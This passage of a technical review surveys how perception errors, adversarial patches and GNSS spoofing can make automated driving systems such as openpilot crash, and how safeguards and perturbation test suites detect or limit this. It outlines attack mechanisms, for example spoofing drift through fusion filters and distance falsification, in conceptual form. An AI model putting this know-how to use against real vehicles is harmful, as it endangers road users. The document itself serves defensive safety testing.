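Developers can use the failures to improve a planner. Sadeghi and colleagues compare their method to fuzzing and say that the crashes can reveal weaknesses that surprise the planner's developers. Fixing a single failure may do little about the rest, so a developer would need to find the weakness that several failures share.

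### Estimating how rare a crash is

Innes and Ramamoorthy give the example of a detector that is 99% accurate and processes 20 images a second. If it has to miss an obstacle for a full second to cause a crash, the probability of a crash is 0.01²⁰, or one in 10⁴⁰.

Their experiment used a simpler car that followed another at 70 km/h and braked if it detected an obstacle within 10 metres. In 10,000 random runs, it never crashed. They then trained a program to make the detector fail more often at the distances where failure mattered, and 52 of 100 runs ended in a crash. They estimated the true probability of a crash at about 5 in 10¹⁵ by weighting each crash according to how likely its sequence of misses was under the original error model. The standard error was almost as large as the estimate, so the estimate is only a rough guide to the scale of the probability.

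Even that scale is doubtful, because the error model determines separately for each frame whether the detector misses the car, based on factors such as the car's distance and how much of it is hidden. Real misses tend to come in runs, since whatever hides a car in one frame usually hides it in the next. If the cause of a miss lasts a second, 20 misses in a row are hardly less likely than one. Crashes from missed detections could then be enormously more common than estimated.

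### Searching for the most likely failure

A different approach is to look for the most probable disturbance that causes a failure, regardless of the detection score. Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, did this for a LiDAR system in rain. Their program chose a disturbance a for each frame and received the reward

- 0 if tracking or prediction failed,
- log p(a) if it had not failed yet, where p(a) is the probability of the disturbance,
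- a large penalty if the recording ended without a failure.

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely sequence that causes a failure has the highest total reward.

In a small demonstration, the program could delete laser points from one vehicle, and each deletion was assigned a probability of 0.1. Every deleted point makes a disturbance nine times less likely, so the program searches for a failure that deletes as few points as possible. It caused a failure by deleting 15 points in a single frame. The detector then reported the vehicle as facing almost backwards, and the system predicted that the vehicle would drive the opposite way. An existing attack that works on one frame at a time deleted 112 points and hid the vehicle completely.

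The main test added simulated rain to 123 nuScenes recordings made in clear weather. Tracking failed if the system lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 metres, and prediction failed if the vehicle's final predicted position was off by more than 15 metres.

| Test | Recordings with a failure, guided search | Recordings with a failure, random search |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain (20 to 40 mm per hour) | 51.2% | 25.1% |
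| Lighter rain (5 to 15 mm per hour) | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| Lighter rain, prediction failures only | 29.3% | 21.9% |

Random search did much better here than in the crash experiments, because losing track of one vehicle is far more common than hitting it. But Delecki and colleagues didn't include a planner, so they couldn't tell which failures mattered. In one recording, rain made a car in the next lane appear to turn into the path of the test vehicle. They suggest this could cause unnecessary hard braking, which is plausible but untested.

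The two methods would work well together. The planner search finds perception errors that lead to a crash, but it doesn't show what could produce them. The rain search starts from a physical cause and traces its effect only as far as the perception output.

### More realistic errors and a learned planner

In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier searches, including the one by Sadeghi and colleagues, for using simple artificial scenes and error models that treat each object separately. Real detectors can report one car twice or misjudge a whole row of parked cars in the same way, and such models can't reproduce these errors. Their model, a neural network trained to imitate a particular detector, can reproduce both. It represents each pattern of errors as a set of internal values, and the search can move these only a limited distance from their average.

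The search was tested on a planner that had learned from human driving, using real scenes from the nuScenes dataset. With errors typical of the BEVFormer detector, the planned path hit another object in 3.36% of scenes. The search raised this to 4.47% when it could move the values by one standard deviation, and to 6.20% when it could move them by three. The errors that caused collisions were no larger than those real detectors make.

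The paper's claim that collisions rose by "up to 85%" comes from the last figure, an increase of just under three percentage points. The planner was simple and collided in more than 3% of scenes without any search, and the open-loop test only checked three-second planned paths against recorded traffic. The result still matters because it shows the same problem with realistic errors and a different type of planner. Most of the harm came from sudden braking or acceleration, sometimes in stationary traffic.

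*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) tested simple controllers for emergency braking and cruise control in a closed loop. In highway runs where the car ahead vanished from the detections for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% ended in a collision, compared with none under normal conditions. The controller treated the reappearing car as a new object and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. Making the car slow down whenever its detections became unstable cut the collision rate to 9.4%.

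They conclude that how long an error lasts matters more than its size. That fits the tracker example, although the harmful duration depends on the system. A tracker with a one-second memory would probably have bridged a gap of 0.4 seconds, but a longer memory also retains phantoms for longer. In the same study, a phantom vehicle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, usually after existing for less than 0.3 seconds.

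### Scoring errors by their effect on driving

If a high detection score doesn't guarantee safe driving, developers need a measure that is closer to the consequences. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard a car would have to brake because of each error. For an object moving at a constant speed, the braking needed is

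a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv·t))

where Δv is the closing speed, R the distance and t the reaction time. For the truck on the example street, 22 metres ahead with a closing speed of 5 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.3 seconds gives 0.6 metres per second squared. If the car doesn't detect the truck until it is 5 metres away, the figure rises to 3.6. NDS would count a missed frame at either distance equally.

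Between 65% and 93% of errors in two sets of real recordings fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues consider critical. The true share of harmless errors is probably higher because the collision check they used ignores lanes. About 90% of the missed cars the check flagged as critical on nuScenes were not in the vehicle's path.

They also found that BEVFusion, the detector that Sadeghi and colleagues imitated, failed to report a car in the same lane for about 16 seconds. A detection more than 2 metres from the car's centre would have counted as a miss, so BEVFusion may have detected the car but misplaced it. The braking needed peaked at 2.4 metres per second squared, below the critical threshold of 4, because both vehicles were slowing to a stop. A gap this long can therefore be fairly harmless, even though a much shorter one during a turn can cause a crash.

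Better detection can make driving worse. Pham Cong and Ho (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran the same detector at low and high resolution and compared the resulting decisions. In one nuScenes frame, the high-resolution version found a bus that the other had missed, but the system misjudged the bus's position and braked hard for something outside its path. The higher resolution changed the braking result in only 273 of 3,376 frames. Where both the perception score and the quality of the decision changed, they moved in opposite directions in 25% to 51% of frames, depending on which score was used. These results support Sadeghi and colleagues' main argument with ordinary detector errors rather than errors found by adversarial search.

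A planner might also cope better if it received an estimate of how reliable each detection was. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compared two driving pipelines in closed-loop tests. The pipeline that passed the perception system's uncertainty to the planner handled complex situations better.

The most direct way to handle missed objects is to look again where they would affect the planner. The system in *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) first processes the camera image at low resolution. It then places imaginary objects around the car one at a time and checks whether each would change the planner's action. It re-examines at high resolution only the places where one would, along with the detections that the current action depends on, and repeats this until no new places need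 checking. Its final action matched that of full high-resolution processing in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels.

This could catch an oncoming car that the low-resolution image misses just before a turn. It can't correct an object that the high-resolution detector also misses or misplaces, because it uses that detector as its standard. It also chooses an action for one frame at a time, so it may miss errors that are small in each frame but gradually pull a tracked vehicle far enough out of position to cause a crash.

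## False perception outputs in openpilot and the safeguards against them

Most of the planners in the previous tests had no backup, so a harmful error in the object list could directly cause a crash. A car on the road usually also has emergency braking, warnings and a driver. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured how many accidents these safeguards can prevent when the perception output is false. They tested openpilot, comma.ai's driver assistance system, which owners can add to more than 300 car models. It controls speed and steering, but the driver has to watch the road at all times.

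### From the network's output to the brakes and steering

Openpilot's neural network estimates the distance and speed of the car ahead from camera images. If the car has radar, the software combines the radar readings with these estimates. The planner uses the result and the driver's set speed to plan the car's acceleration over the next few seconds, and a controller turns that plan into throttle and brake commands. If the reported distance is too long, the car brakes later or not at all.

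For steering, the network outputs a desired curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius of the turn the car should make. It is zero on a straight road and 0.004 per metre on a bend with a radius of 250 metres. The software converts the curvature into a steering angle. Chen and colleagues tested openpilot 0.9.7. According to the release notes for that version, the network also receives its own previous curvature as an input, which makes the steering smoother.

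### Changing the outputs instead of printing patches

Chen and colleagues were interested in adversarial patches, which are patterns that make a network misread an image. An attacker could put one on the road or on the back of the car ahead. Only some patches cause a false output that leads to dangerous driving, so the researchers left out the patches and changed the outputs directly while openpilot drove in the MetaDrive simulator. They used three types of fault:

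- **Distance:** Once the car ahead was within 80 metres, it appeared 10 metres farther away than it was, and the error grew to 38 metres at close range. These amounts came from Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*.
- **Curvature:** The desired curvature changed by 3% while the car drove over the spot where a patch would be. The model for this was *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), the study of road patches that look like dirt.
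- **Mixed:** Both errors occurred in the same run.

The car cruised at 80 km/h and started either 60 or 230 metres behind the car ahead. In four of the six scenarios, the car ahead drove at a steady 48 km/h, sped up, slowed down, or braked suddenly to a stop. In the other two, another car cut in, or the nearer of two cars ahead changed lanes. The researchers ran each combination of fault type, starting distance and scenario ten times, for a total of 360 runs, or 120 for each of the three fault types. They repeated the whole set for each combination of safeguards.

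Without safeguards, all 360 runs ended in an accident. With the distance fault, the car hit the one ahead in 82.5% of runs. In the rest, it left its lane or hit a car beside it, for instance after taking a bend too fast. The curvature fault always made the car leave its lane or hit a car beside it.

Openpilot also crashed in 12 of 120 fault-free runs. Ten of these crashes happened in the scenario where the car ahead braked suddenly. Comma.ai's *Limitations* page warns that openpilot may not stop in time for a vehicle that stops quickly. Roughly a tenth of the accidents in the main test might therefore have happened anyway.

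### How a 3% error could take a car out of its lane

A wrong curvature in a single frame does almost nothing. The software limits how quickly the steering can turn, and Sato and colleagues calculated that one false frame can move a car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres at 72 km/h before the next frame arrives. The error has to persist. If nothing corrects it, the sideways deviation after t seconds is about

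y = ½ · Δκ · (vt)²

where Δκ is the error in curvature and v the speed. On the 250-metre bend, 3% of the curvature is 0.00012 per metre. At 80 km/h, this error moves the car 3 centimetres in the first second but about 75 centimetres in five, because the deviation grows with the square of time.

However, this calculation probably doesn't describe what happened in the simulator, where the car had an accident in every run. The camera would show the drift, and the network would increase the steering to correct it. On a straight road, where the steering is zero, a 3% change would have no effect. Chen and colleagues don't say what the 3% is a percentage of, but they equate it with a steering adjustment of up to 10 degrees. If they mean the steering wheel, 10 degrees adds about 0.004 per metre of curvature in a typical car, enough to move the car a metre sideways in one second. The error was therefore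 probably much larger than "3%" suggests, at least in some runs.

### The safeguards

| Safeguard | What it observes | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking (AEB) | Distance to the car ahead and closing speed | Brakes in three stages as the time to a collision falls |
| Firmware check | Openpilot's commands | Blocks acceleration above 2 m/s² and braking above 3.5 m/s² |
| Simulated driver | Warnings, unexpected acceleration, speed, following distance, cars cutting in and distance from the lane lines | Brakes or steers 2.5 seconds after noticing a problem |
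| Learned model | Speed, distance, lane lines, and recent throttle and steering | Takes over when its commands and openpilot's have differed by enough in total |

The researchers tested two versions of AEB. One used the same false distance as openpilot, and the other had its own sensor. AEB divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision, and begins to brake when this falls below v/3.8 seconds, where v is the car's speed in metres per second. It brakes fully below v/9.8 seconds. At 80 km/h, these limits are 5.9 and 2.3 seconds.

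If the car is still travelling at 80 km/h when it is 20 metres behind a car doing 48 km/h, the time to collision is 2.2 seconds, and AEB with its own sensor brakes fully. With the false distance of 58 metres, AEB calculates 6.5 seconds and doesn't brake.

The firmware check copies a real one in the device that connects openpilot to the car. The real device also stops openpilot's control when the driver presses the brake, according to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a comma.ai article. The device has no information about the road, so it can't detect when a car in the way makes a permitted acceleration dangerous. Comma.ai's *Safety* page explains that the steering limits still allow the car to move a metre sideways in 0.9 seconds, before a driver with a 2.5-second reaction time could respond.

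The learned model was a small neural network trained on normal driving. It detected faults by keeping a running total of mismatches, much like LD3, the lane-based defence against GPS spoofing. The researchers gave it correct data, as if it came from a separate sensor.

### How many accidents each one prevented

| Safeguards | Distance fault | Curvature fault | Mixed fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB, same data as openpilot | 19% | 40% | 26% |
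| AEB, own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Learned model | 33% | 40% | 23% |
| Driver and firmware check | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, check and AEB with the same data | 51% | 47% | 50% |
| Driver, check and AEB with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

The researchers didn't test the firmware check alone. In the driver-only test with the distance fault, the published accident and prevention rates add up to 92% rather than 100%. The most likely reason is a misprint in the collision rate (51.17% instead of 59.17%), in which case the 40% prevention rate in the table is right.

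Small differences in this table mean little. Under the curvature fault, the distance data was correct, so both versions of AEB should have performed about equally. They did when used alone, at 40% and 41%, but reached 47% and 53% when combined with the driver and the firmware check, so a gap of six points can arise by chance. The ten repetitions also covered only 12 different situations per fault, so changing one situation from always crashing to never crashing shifts the result by eight points.

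The difference between 19% and 100% for the distance fault is far too large to be due to chance. AEB depends on the distance to the car ahead, and in one version it used the distance that the researchers had falsified.

The 100% figure depends on automatic emergency braking (AEB) that activates unusually early. When the car is travelling at 80 km/h and the one ahead at 48 km/h, the simulated system starts braking at 90% force from 53 metres away. Real systems often brake much later to avoid false alarms.

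AEB also prevented about 40% of the accidents from the curvature fault, although it doesn't steer. According to Chen and colleagues, the car was accelerating towards the one ahead, and AEB stopped it before it left the lane. All six scenarios had a car ahead, so AEB presumably wouldn't prevent these accidents on an empty road.

A driver who reacted faster prevented more of these accidents. The driver prevented 78% of those from the curvature fault when reacting in one second, compared with 40% when reacting in 3.5 seconds. When the researchers cut road friction by three quarters, as on ice, the driver, firmware check and AEB with the same data together prevented 18% of the accidents, down from 47%.

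### Why a separate sensor may not be enough

Zhou and colleagues altered the camera images that openpilot received and also found that safeguards worked better with separate data than with shared data. A simulated driver and a firmware check together prevented 17.4% of collisions when automatic emergency braking (AEB) was off. Adding AEB that used the same altered images made no difference, but adding AEB with its own camera increased the share prevented to 51.3%. The safeguards still failed in almost half the runs because the car's speed changed so gradually that AEB acted too late.

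Zhou and colleagues also added a simulated radar that gave the correct distance, which openpilot merged with the camera's false one. This reduced the error, but the cars still collided. The merged distance is a weighted average, so it keeps part of the camera's error, whereas a separate AEB system can act on the correct distance alone.

A safeguard needs to drive well as well as receive correct data. Under the distance fault, the learned model cut collisions with the car ahead from 82.5% to 1.7%, but lane departures and side collisions rose from 17.5% to 65.8%.

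Sato and colleagues installed openpilot on a Toyota Camry and falsified its lane output on a quiet dead-end road, with cardboard boxes just outside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the false output and in none of the ten without it. Openpilot's lane departure warning did not activate because it used the same lane detection. According to comma.ai's *Integration with Stock Features*, openpilot replaces the factory lane departure warning with its own but keeps the factory collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

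The Camry's collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average less than half a second before impact, and its AEB never braked. These factory systems didn't depend on openpilot's lane output, but they detect obstacles ahead, not lane departures. The boxes may also have been harder to detect than a real vehicle, so the test doesn't prove that AEB would miss a truck.

A network's own estimate of its uncertainty can provide some protection without another sensor. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) used this estimate to make openpilot rely less on uncertain predictions. In a simulator, a road patch pushed the original system 0.8 to 1.2 metres off course. The modified system still deviated, but much less. This approach works only if the attack raises the network's estimated uncertainty, and an attacker could try to design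 a patch that doesn't.

### When safeguards get in each other's way

Under the mixed fault, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents. With AEB and the firmware check added, the rate fell to between 50% and 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to AEB, which had the highest priority in their simulation. When it braked, it overrode the driver, who might have been steering back into the lane.

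This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Without AEB, the driver and firmware check together prevented only 38%, so most of the fall occurred before AEB was added, and adding it improved the result. The firmware check made little difference under the other two faults, and the paper doesn't explain why it would do so much harm here. It may also have limited the driver's commands, but a software error or a difference between the two sets of runs could equally be responsible.

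The priority order also differs from the rules for real cars. UN Regulation 152, published by UNECE, the UN body responsible for vehicle rules, requires that drivers be able to override AEB at any time, for example by steering. A car that follows this rule should have less conflict between AEB and the driver, provided the driver reacts in time.

### How well a changed output represents a patch

Chen and colleagues changed the perception outputs, which let them test every safeguard against the same fault hundreds of times without making a patch for each scene or endangering anyone. They could also be sure that the false value reached the planner.

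These results don't show how often a patch would cause such an error. Sato and colleagues tested their printed patch only on a paper road at 1:12 scale. The false steering angle was within 5% of the intended one, which is good evidence that the pattern still works after printing. In the Camry test, they inserted the false output with software, so no real car drove over a patch. The evidence for distance errors is even further from a physical attack, because Zhou and colleagues also used software to alter the camera images.

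A changed output can also be easier to notice than the attack it represents. At 20 metres, the distance error in the openpilot study jumps from 15 to 38 metres, so the car ahead suddenly appears 23 metres farther away. When Zhou and colleagues compared altered images with altered outputs, the altered outputs caused more obvious changes in distance, speed and acceleration. Because the simulated driver reacts to unexpected acceleration, these more obvious changes may have made the driver look more effective.

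The opposite problem could arise if a patch affects several outputs at once. A patch on the road can bend the detected lane lines as well as the desired curvature, which is why the Camry's lane departure warning did not go off. Chen and colleagues apparently changed only the curvature, so the warning could still alert their simulated driver. In simulations based on real driving recordings, Sato and colleagues' patches took the car out of its lane in about 0.9 seconds on average. A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react would almost always be too late, yet Chen and colleagues' simulated driver prevented 48% of the accidents from the curvature fault.

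This success may also be partly because the driver began to correct the steering whenever the car came within half a metre of a lane line. Openpilot came that close in four of the six scenarios even without a fault, so the driver may sometimes have reacted before the fault took effect. For both reasons, the 48% is probably too optimistic for a real patch.

The results for AEB may also be optimistic. With its own sensor, AEB prevented every accident caused by the distance fault, but only about half of those in Zhou and colleagues' tests with altered images. Those tests used an older version of openpilot, higher speeds and a different simulator, so the type of attack may not be the main reason for the difference.

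Newer versions of openpilot make the substitution less useful in their experimental mode. The default mode in *openpilot 0.10*, released in 2025, still controls speed with conventional rules based on the car ahead, so a false distance would have much the same effect as before. In experimental mode, a network chooses the acceleration itself and, according to *openpilot 0.11*, uses the reported car ahead only as a fallback. Changing the reported distance would then have little effect in most situations, but a patch could still mislead the network through the camera image.

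## Extending perturbation tests to position data and perception outputs

Most of the experiments described so far used tests that researchers had written for one system. For camera images and laser scans, testers can instead use a ready-made library that applies the same perturbations, at the same severity levels, to any system. No equivalent library seems to cover both position data and perception outputs. Judging by the existing libraries, one would need a list of perturbations, a severity scale for each, and a way to find the combinations that cause failures.

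### How PerturbationDrive tests a driving system

PerturbationDrive is an open-source library for testing driver assistance systems that use cameras. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco describe its original set of image perturbations in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025). They found 38 kinds in the research literature and kept 32. They dropped zoom blur because it took too long to calculate, and the other five because they could make the scene unrealistic or impossible to drive in, for instance by turning the road upside down.

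*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes a larger version. Its 38 static perturbations change each frame separately, for example by adding noise, blur or fog, or swapping colours. Dynamic perturbations continue from one frame to the next, so simulated raindrops land on the lens and slide down it. Attention-guided perturbations alter only the parts of the image that most influence the network's output.

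Each perturbation has five severity levels. For the static ones, three people independently watched the effect grow stronger until they could no longer tell how to drive. The highest level is just below that point, and the levels rise to it in equal steps. A person could still drive using any of these images, so a failure points to a weakness in the system.

Testers can apply the perturbations to recorded images or to a running simulator. In the simulator, the standard procedure is to start at a low severity and increase it until the car fails or passes every level.

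The library can also search for harmful combinations of road and perturbation. An evolutionary algorithm creates a group of tests, keeps those that bring the car closest to failure, and varies them to create the next group. Each test has four settings: the number of turns in the road, their average sharpness, the type of perturbation and its severity. By default, the search runs 75 tests in each of 50 generations, which comes to 3,750 tests of 30 seconds, or about 31 hours of simulated driving. (The paper gives an upper limit of 7,500 tests without explaining the difference.)

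This kind of search works best when it can order the values of each setting, but perturbation types such as fog and blur have no natural order. Leonhard and colleagues therefore ranked 49 perturbations by how badly they affected one lane-keeping network in 2,450 simulated drives. That ranking may not hold for other systems. In the 2025 tests, researchers trained the same type of network separately for two simulators. With false colours, it completed 24% of drives in one simulator and 82% in the other. With snow, it completed 30% and 96%, respectively.

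### A road test with 72 perturbations

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (July 2026) applied this method to a real Volkswagen Passat in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. They tested two driving systems with 41 camera and 31 LiDAR perturbations. One was an end-to-end network that steered by camera images. The other was Autoware Mini, a small modular system that groups LiDAR points into objects and plans a path around them. The car drove at 20 km/h along a public street with three bends, parked cars and no lane markings.

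The researchers tested at three levels:

| Level | What they did | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Perturbed a two-minute recording and compared the system's outputs with the originals | 298 |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Replayed recordings on the car's computers to check that each perturbation ran fast enough | 298 |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Perturbed live sensor data while the car drove | 119 |

To qualify for the road test, a perturbation had to take less than 33 milliseconds per camera image or 200 milliseconds per LiDAR scan. Most of the camera perturbations met the limit. Several detailed simulations of weather in LiDAR data were far too slow, including a snow model that took about 36 seconds per scan. The team's simplified snow model took 1.6 milliseconds.

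On the road, 15 of the 36 camera perturbations that qualified made the car fail at one or more severity levels, as did 16 of the 20 LiDAR perturbations. The camera network failed in many ways, such as steering so erratically that the run could not begin, or taking a bend too wide or too sharply. Most of the LiDAR failures were collisions with obstacles such as parked cars. The two driving systems and the severity scales were different, so these counts don't show that cameras are more robust than LiDAR.

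### What the offline scores missed

For the camera network, the main offline score was the average squared change in the steering command. Its rank correlation with failures on the road was 0.56, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. None of the five worst camera tests offline were among the five worst on the road. For LiDAR, the offline score was the share of objects the system still detected. Its correlation with failures was 0.40, and two of the five worst tests were the same in both rankings.

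The camera result of zero out of five probably makes the offline test look worse than it is. The 119 road runs amount to about one for each combination of perturbation and severity, so each combination either passed or failed, and dozens tied for worst. Any "top five" chosen from that tie is largely arbitrary. The four camera perturbations with the largest average offline errors all made the car fail at the highest severity, so the offline test did identify some of the dangerous ones.

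The individual mismatches are better evidence:

| Perturbation | Offline result | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops on the camera | Steering error 0.80 | Completed the route at the highest severity |
| High-pass filter on the camera image | Steering error 0.10 | Collision after 96% of the route at the highest severity |
| Random removal of laser points | 74% of detections kept | Completed the route at the highest severity |
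| Impulse noise in the laser points | 96% of detections kept | Failed at every severity |

With only one run for each, some of these outcomes could be chance. A car that collides after 96% of a route might well finish it on the next attempt. But impulse noise caused a failure in all three of its runs while barely changing the number of detections, which is harder to attribute to chance.

Flickering detections may explain part of the mismatch. In the LiDAR runs that succeeded, the system detected vehicles within 5 metres in at least 94% of frames on average. But Lambertenghi and colleagues saw vehicles disappear and reappear from one frame to the next, and they suspect that even brief gaps could cause a collision. They didn't measure how long the gaps lasted. A tester could check this by removing the same number of detections from the object list, first in scattered frames and then in consecutive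 ones.

### The position data on the Passat

The Passat also carried a satellite and motion-sensor system that measured its position to within about 2 centimetres. Modular driving software used this position data to drive, and the researchers used it to measure how far the car strayed from its normal path. None of the 72 perturbations altered the position data.

The same software could perturb position data fairly easily. A small program already intercepts each sensor message, changes it and passes it on, and it could do the same with position messages. A position is only a few numbers, so the speed problem that ruled out some of the LiDAR perturbations would disappear. The end-to-end camera network would not be affected, because it receives only images.

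The tester would have to keep an unaltered copy of the position for measurement. If the false position also went into the driving record, a car half a metre off-centre could appear centred.

Other tools cover parts of the problem. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* provides 94 fault routines (41 for cameras, 27 for LiDAR and 26 for radar) but none for satellite receivers. It cites earlier work by Matos and colleagues, who injected noise and silent failures into satellite and motion-sensor data in CARLA and Autoware. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) comes closest to a general method. In its test system for a self-driving racing car, a tester can delay or stop a message, multiply its values, or add an offset or noise to them. The published example applies these faults to the car's position estimate.

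So the software is the easy part. What testers lack is a shared severity scale and a way to judge which perturbations are realistic.

### A GNSS attack as a graph

The survey by Zhang and colleagues, which draws each attack as a graph of errors, is a good starting point for judging realism. Every error in a graph can carry ratings, including these three:

| Attribute | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
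| Precision | The attacker can't control the error | The attacker aims for a particular error, with considerable uncertainty | The attacker controls the error precisely and reliably |
| Continuity | The error lasts one frame | The error affects several frames, but not consistently | The error occurs reliably in every frame |
| Intensity | The error looks like an ordinary fault or isn't noticeable | The error is noticeable but has limited impact | The error clearly exceeds ordinary faults |

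The survey rates an attack's precision no higher than medium if conditions outside the attacker's control make the attack less accurate. It also rates continuity no higher than medium if the attack works in fewer than 90% of frames.

In GNSS spoofing, false signals cause an error in the receiver's position. This error reaches the car's localization only if the satellite position dominates the fusion filter. The resulting localization error has high continuity and high intensity. It can send the car along the wrong route or lead the planner to choose a path off the road.

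Zhang and colleagues give several reasons why such an attack is hard to control. The false signals must match the real ones in frequency, phase and timing. Background noise and incomplete knowledge of the target's hardware often limit precision to about a metre. To get past the fusion filter, an attacker often has to start with a small error and let it grow, which requires continuous control of the receiver. The survey identifies this requirement as the main bottleneck.

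A precision of one metre is poor for an attack on lane keeping, because a deviation of about 0.9 metres takes a car off a typical local road. A tester can enter an offset of exactly 0.4 metres in software, but someone using a transmitter might produce an offset anywhere from zero to more than a metre.

The one-metre figure is an expert judgement, and the survey reports no new measurement to support it. Its graphs are also qualitative. Fifteen specialists in vehicle security each reviewed a graph of a paper they had written or knew well, and at least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each aspect of accuracy. Only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs represented uncertainty. The ratings can therefore help a tester rule out implausible perturbations, but they can't be used to assign probabilities to the rest.

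The survey also found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localization had been tested with sensor fusion. A suite that perturbs data before and after fusion would help fill that gap.

### A drift before and after fusion

Suppose a tester makes the receiver's position drift sideways at 0.1 metres per second. After nine seconds, the false position is 0.9 metres from the true one. The car has probably moved much less, because it steers by the fused position.

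The simplified filter from the Apollo example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the filter receives one satellite position per second, followed by five correct LiDAR positions. After n seconds, the remaining error in the fused position is

eₙ = s · [(1 − K) · eₙ₋₁ + K · 0.1n]

where K is the gain for the satellite position and s is the share of the error that remains after the five LiDAR positions. With the earlier numbers, K is 0.1 and s is 0.18 when the filter's uncertainty is low. When that uncertainty is high and the LiDAR match is poor, K is 0.5 and s is 0.69. The calculation assumes that the filter is equally uncertain before each satellite update and that the motion sensors add no error.

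The table shows the error just after each satellite update, before the LiDAR positions reduce it:

| Time | Error at the receiver | Fused error, low uncertainty | Fused error, high uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0.3 m | 3 cm | 19 cm |
| 6 s | 0.6 m | 7 cm | 42 cm |
| 7 s | 0.7 m | Filter rejects the false position | 49 cm |
| 9 s | 0.9 m | Filter rejects the false position | 65 cm |

In the low-uncertainty case, the outlier test rejects any satellite position more than 0.62 metres from the filter's prediction. The fused position is never off by more than 7 centimetres, which a passenger wouldn't notice. In the high-uncertainty case, the false position passes the test every time. The LiDAR positions reduce the final error from 65 centimetres to 45, and the drift continues from there. If the error grows large enough for the filter to reject the LiDAR positions instead, the take-over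 effect begins.

A tester who adds 0.9 metres directly to the fused position skips all of this, so calling the result a test of a 0.9-metre spoofing attack would be misleading. For position data, a severity scale should therefore record both the error the tester injected and the error that remained after fusion.

### A possible set of perturbations

The table below synthesizes the published experiments and is not an existing test suite. Most of its realism limits come from applying the survey's ideas of precision, continuity and intensity to each case.

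| Perturbation | Severity measure | Realism limit | Failure to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position offset | Metres, sideways and along the road | A spoofer can rarely aim more precisely than about a metre, and a sudden jump may fail the outlier test | The car drives off-centre or takes a false exit |
| Position drift | Metres per second, and duration | A spoofer must control the receiver continuously while other sensors pull the estimate back | The filter starts rejecting correct LiDAR positions |
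| Frozen position | Seconds, and distance driven in that time | Speed and motion sensors contradict it | The car misses a turn |
| Position noise | Typical size in metres, and how long each error lasts | Real errors depend on the surroundings and can last for many readings | The steering swings from side to side |
| Position loss | Seconds without a position | Real signals often fade and return instead of stopping cleanly | The estimate drifts while its reported uncertainty stays low |
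| Missed object | Seconds missing in a row, and distance to the object | An attacker must hide it in nearly every frame, and another sensor may still detect it | The car brakes late or turns across traffic |
| Shifted object | Error in position and speed | An attacker seldom controls the exact values | The car brakes late, or the system predicts a false path |
| Invented object | Distance from the car, and duration | Phantoms are hardest to create close to the car, and must usually last several frames | The car brakes hard or swerves |
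| Flickering object | Share of frames missing, and longest gap | Real misses tend to come in runs, and the tracker bridges short gaps | The tracker loses the object's history, or the planner keeps changing its path |

Position loss shows why the realism limit matters. *Autonomous Agricultural Tractor* (2026) describes a farm vehicle that kept tracking its position through a simulated 20-second loss of satellite signals. By the paper's own account, real signals degrade gradually and intermittently, in a pattern that depends on reflections from the surroundings. The paper doesn't report the position error at the end of the 20 seconds, the result a tester would most want.

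The tractor's filter also increased its uncertainty by a fixed, hand-tuned amount for each second without a signal. According to the paper, this rule would underestimate the uncertainty after a long signal loss. A filter with an outlier test like Apollo's could then fail a second time when the signal returns, by rejecting the correct satellite position because it differs too much from the filter's own drifted estimate.

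Delay could be another row, for positions as well as objects. *FaultGene* delays sensor data by a chosen amount and counts a frame as lost if the delay exceeds what the perception model can tolerate. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data by one second in a nuScenes scene, a detector that combined LiDAR data with camera images missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

Test suites may also need to include wrong labels. When Zhang and colleagues switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second, the tracker discarded the car's history and began a new track. The system then had too little data to predict where the car was going. The car's position had been correct throughout, so a suite that only moved or removed objects would have missed this failure.

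### What makes a test fair

PerturbationDrive limits severity to levels at which a person can still tell how to drive. That rule doesn't transfer to position data, since nobody can look at a pair of coordinates and judge whether they are right. It doesn't work for an object list either, because if a tester deletes a truck and the planner has no other information, even a perfect planner will drive into the truck.

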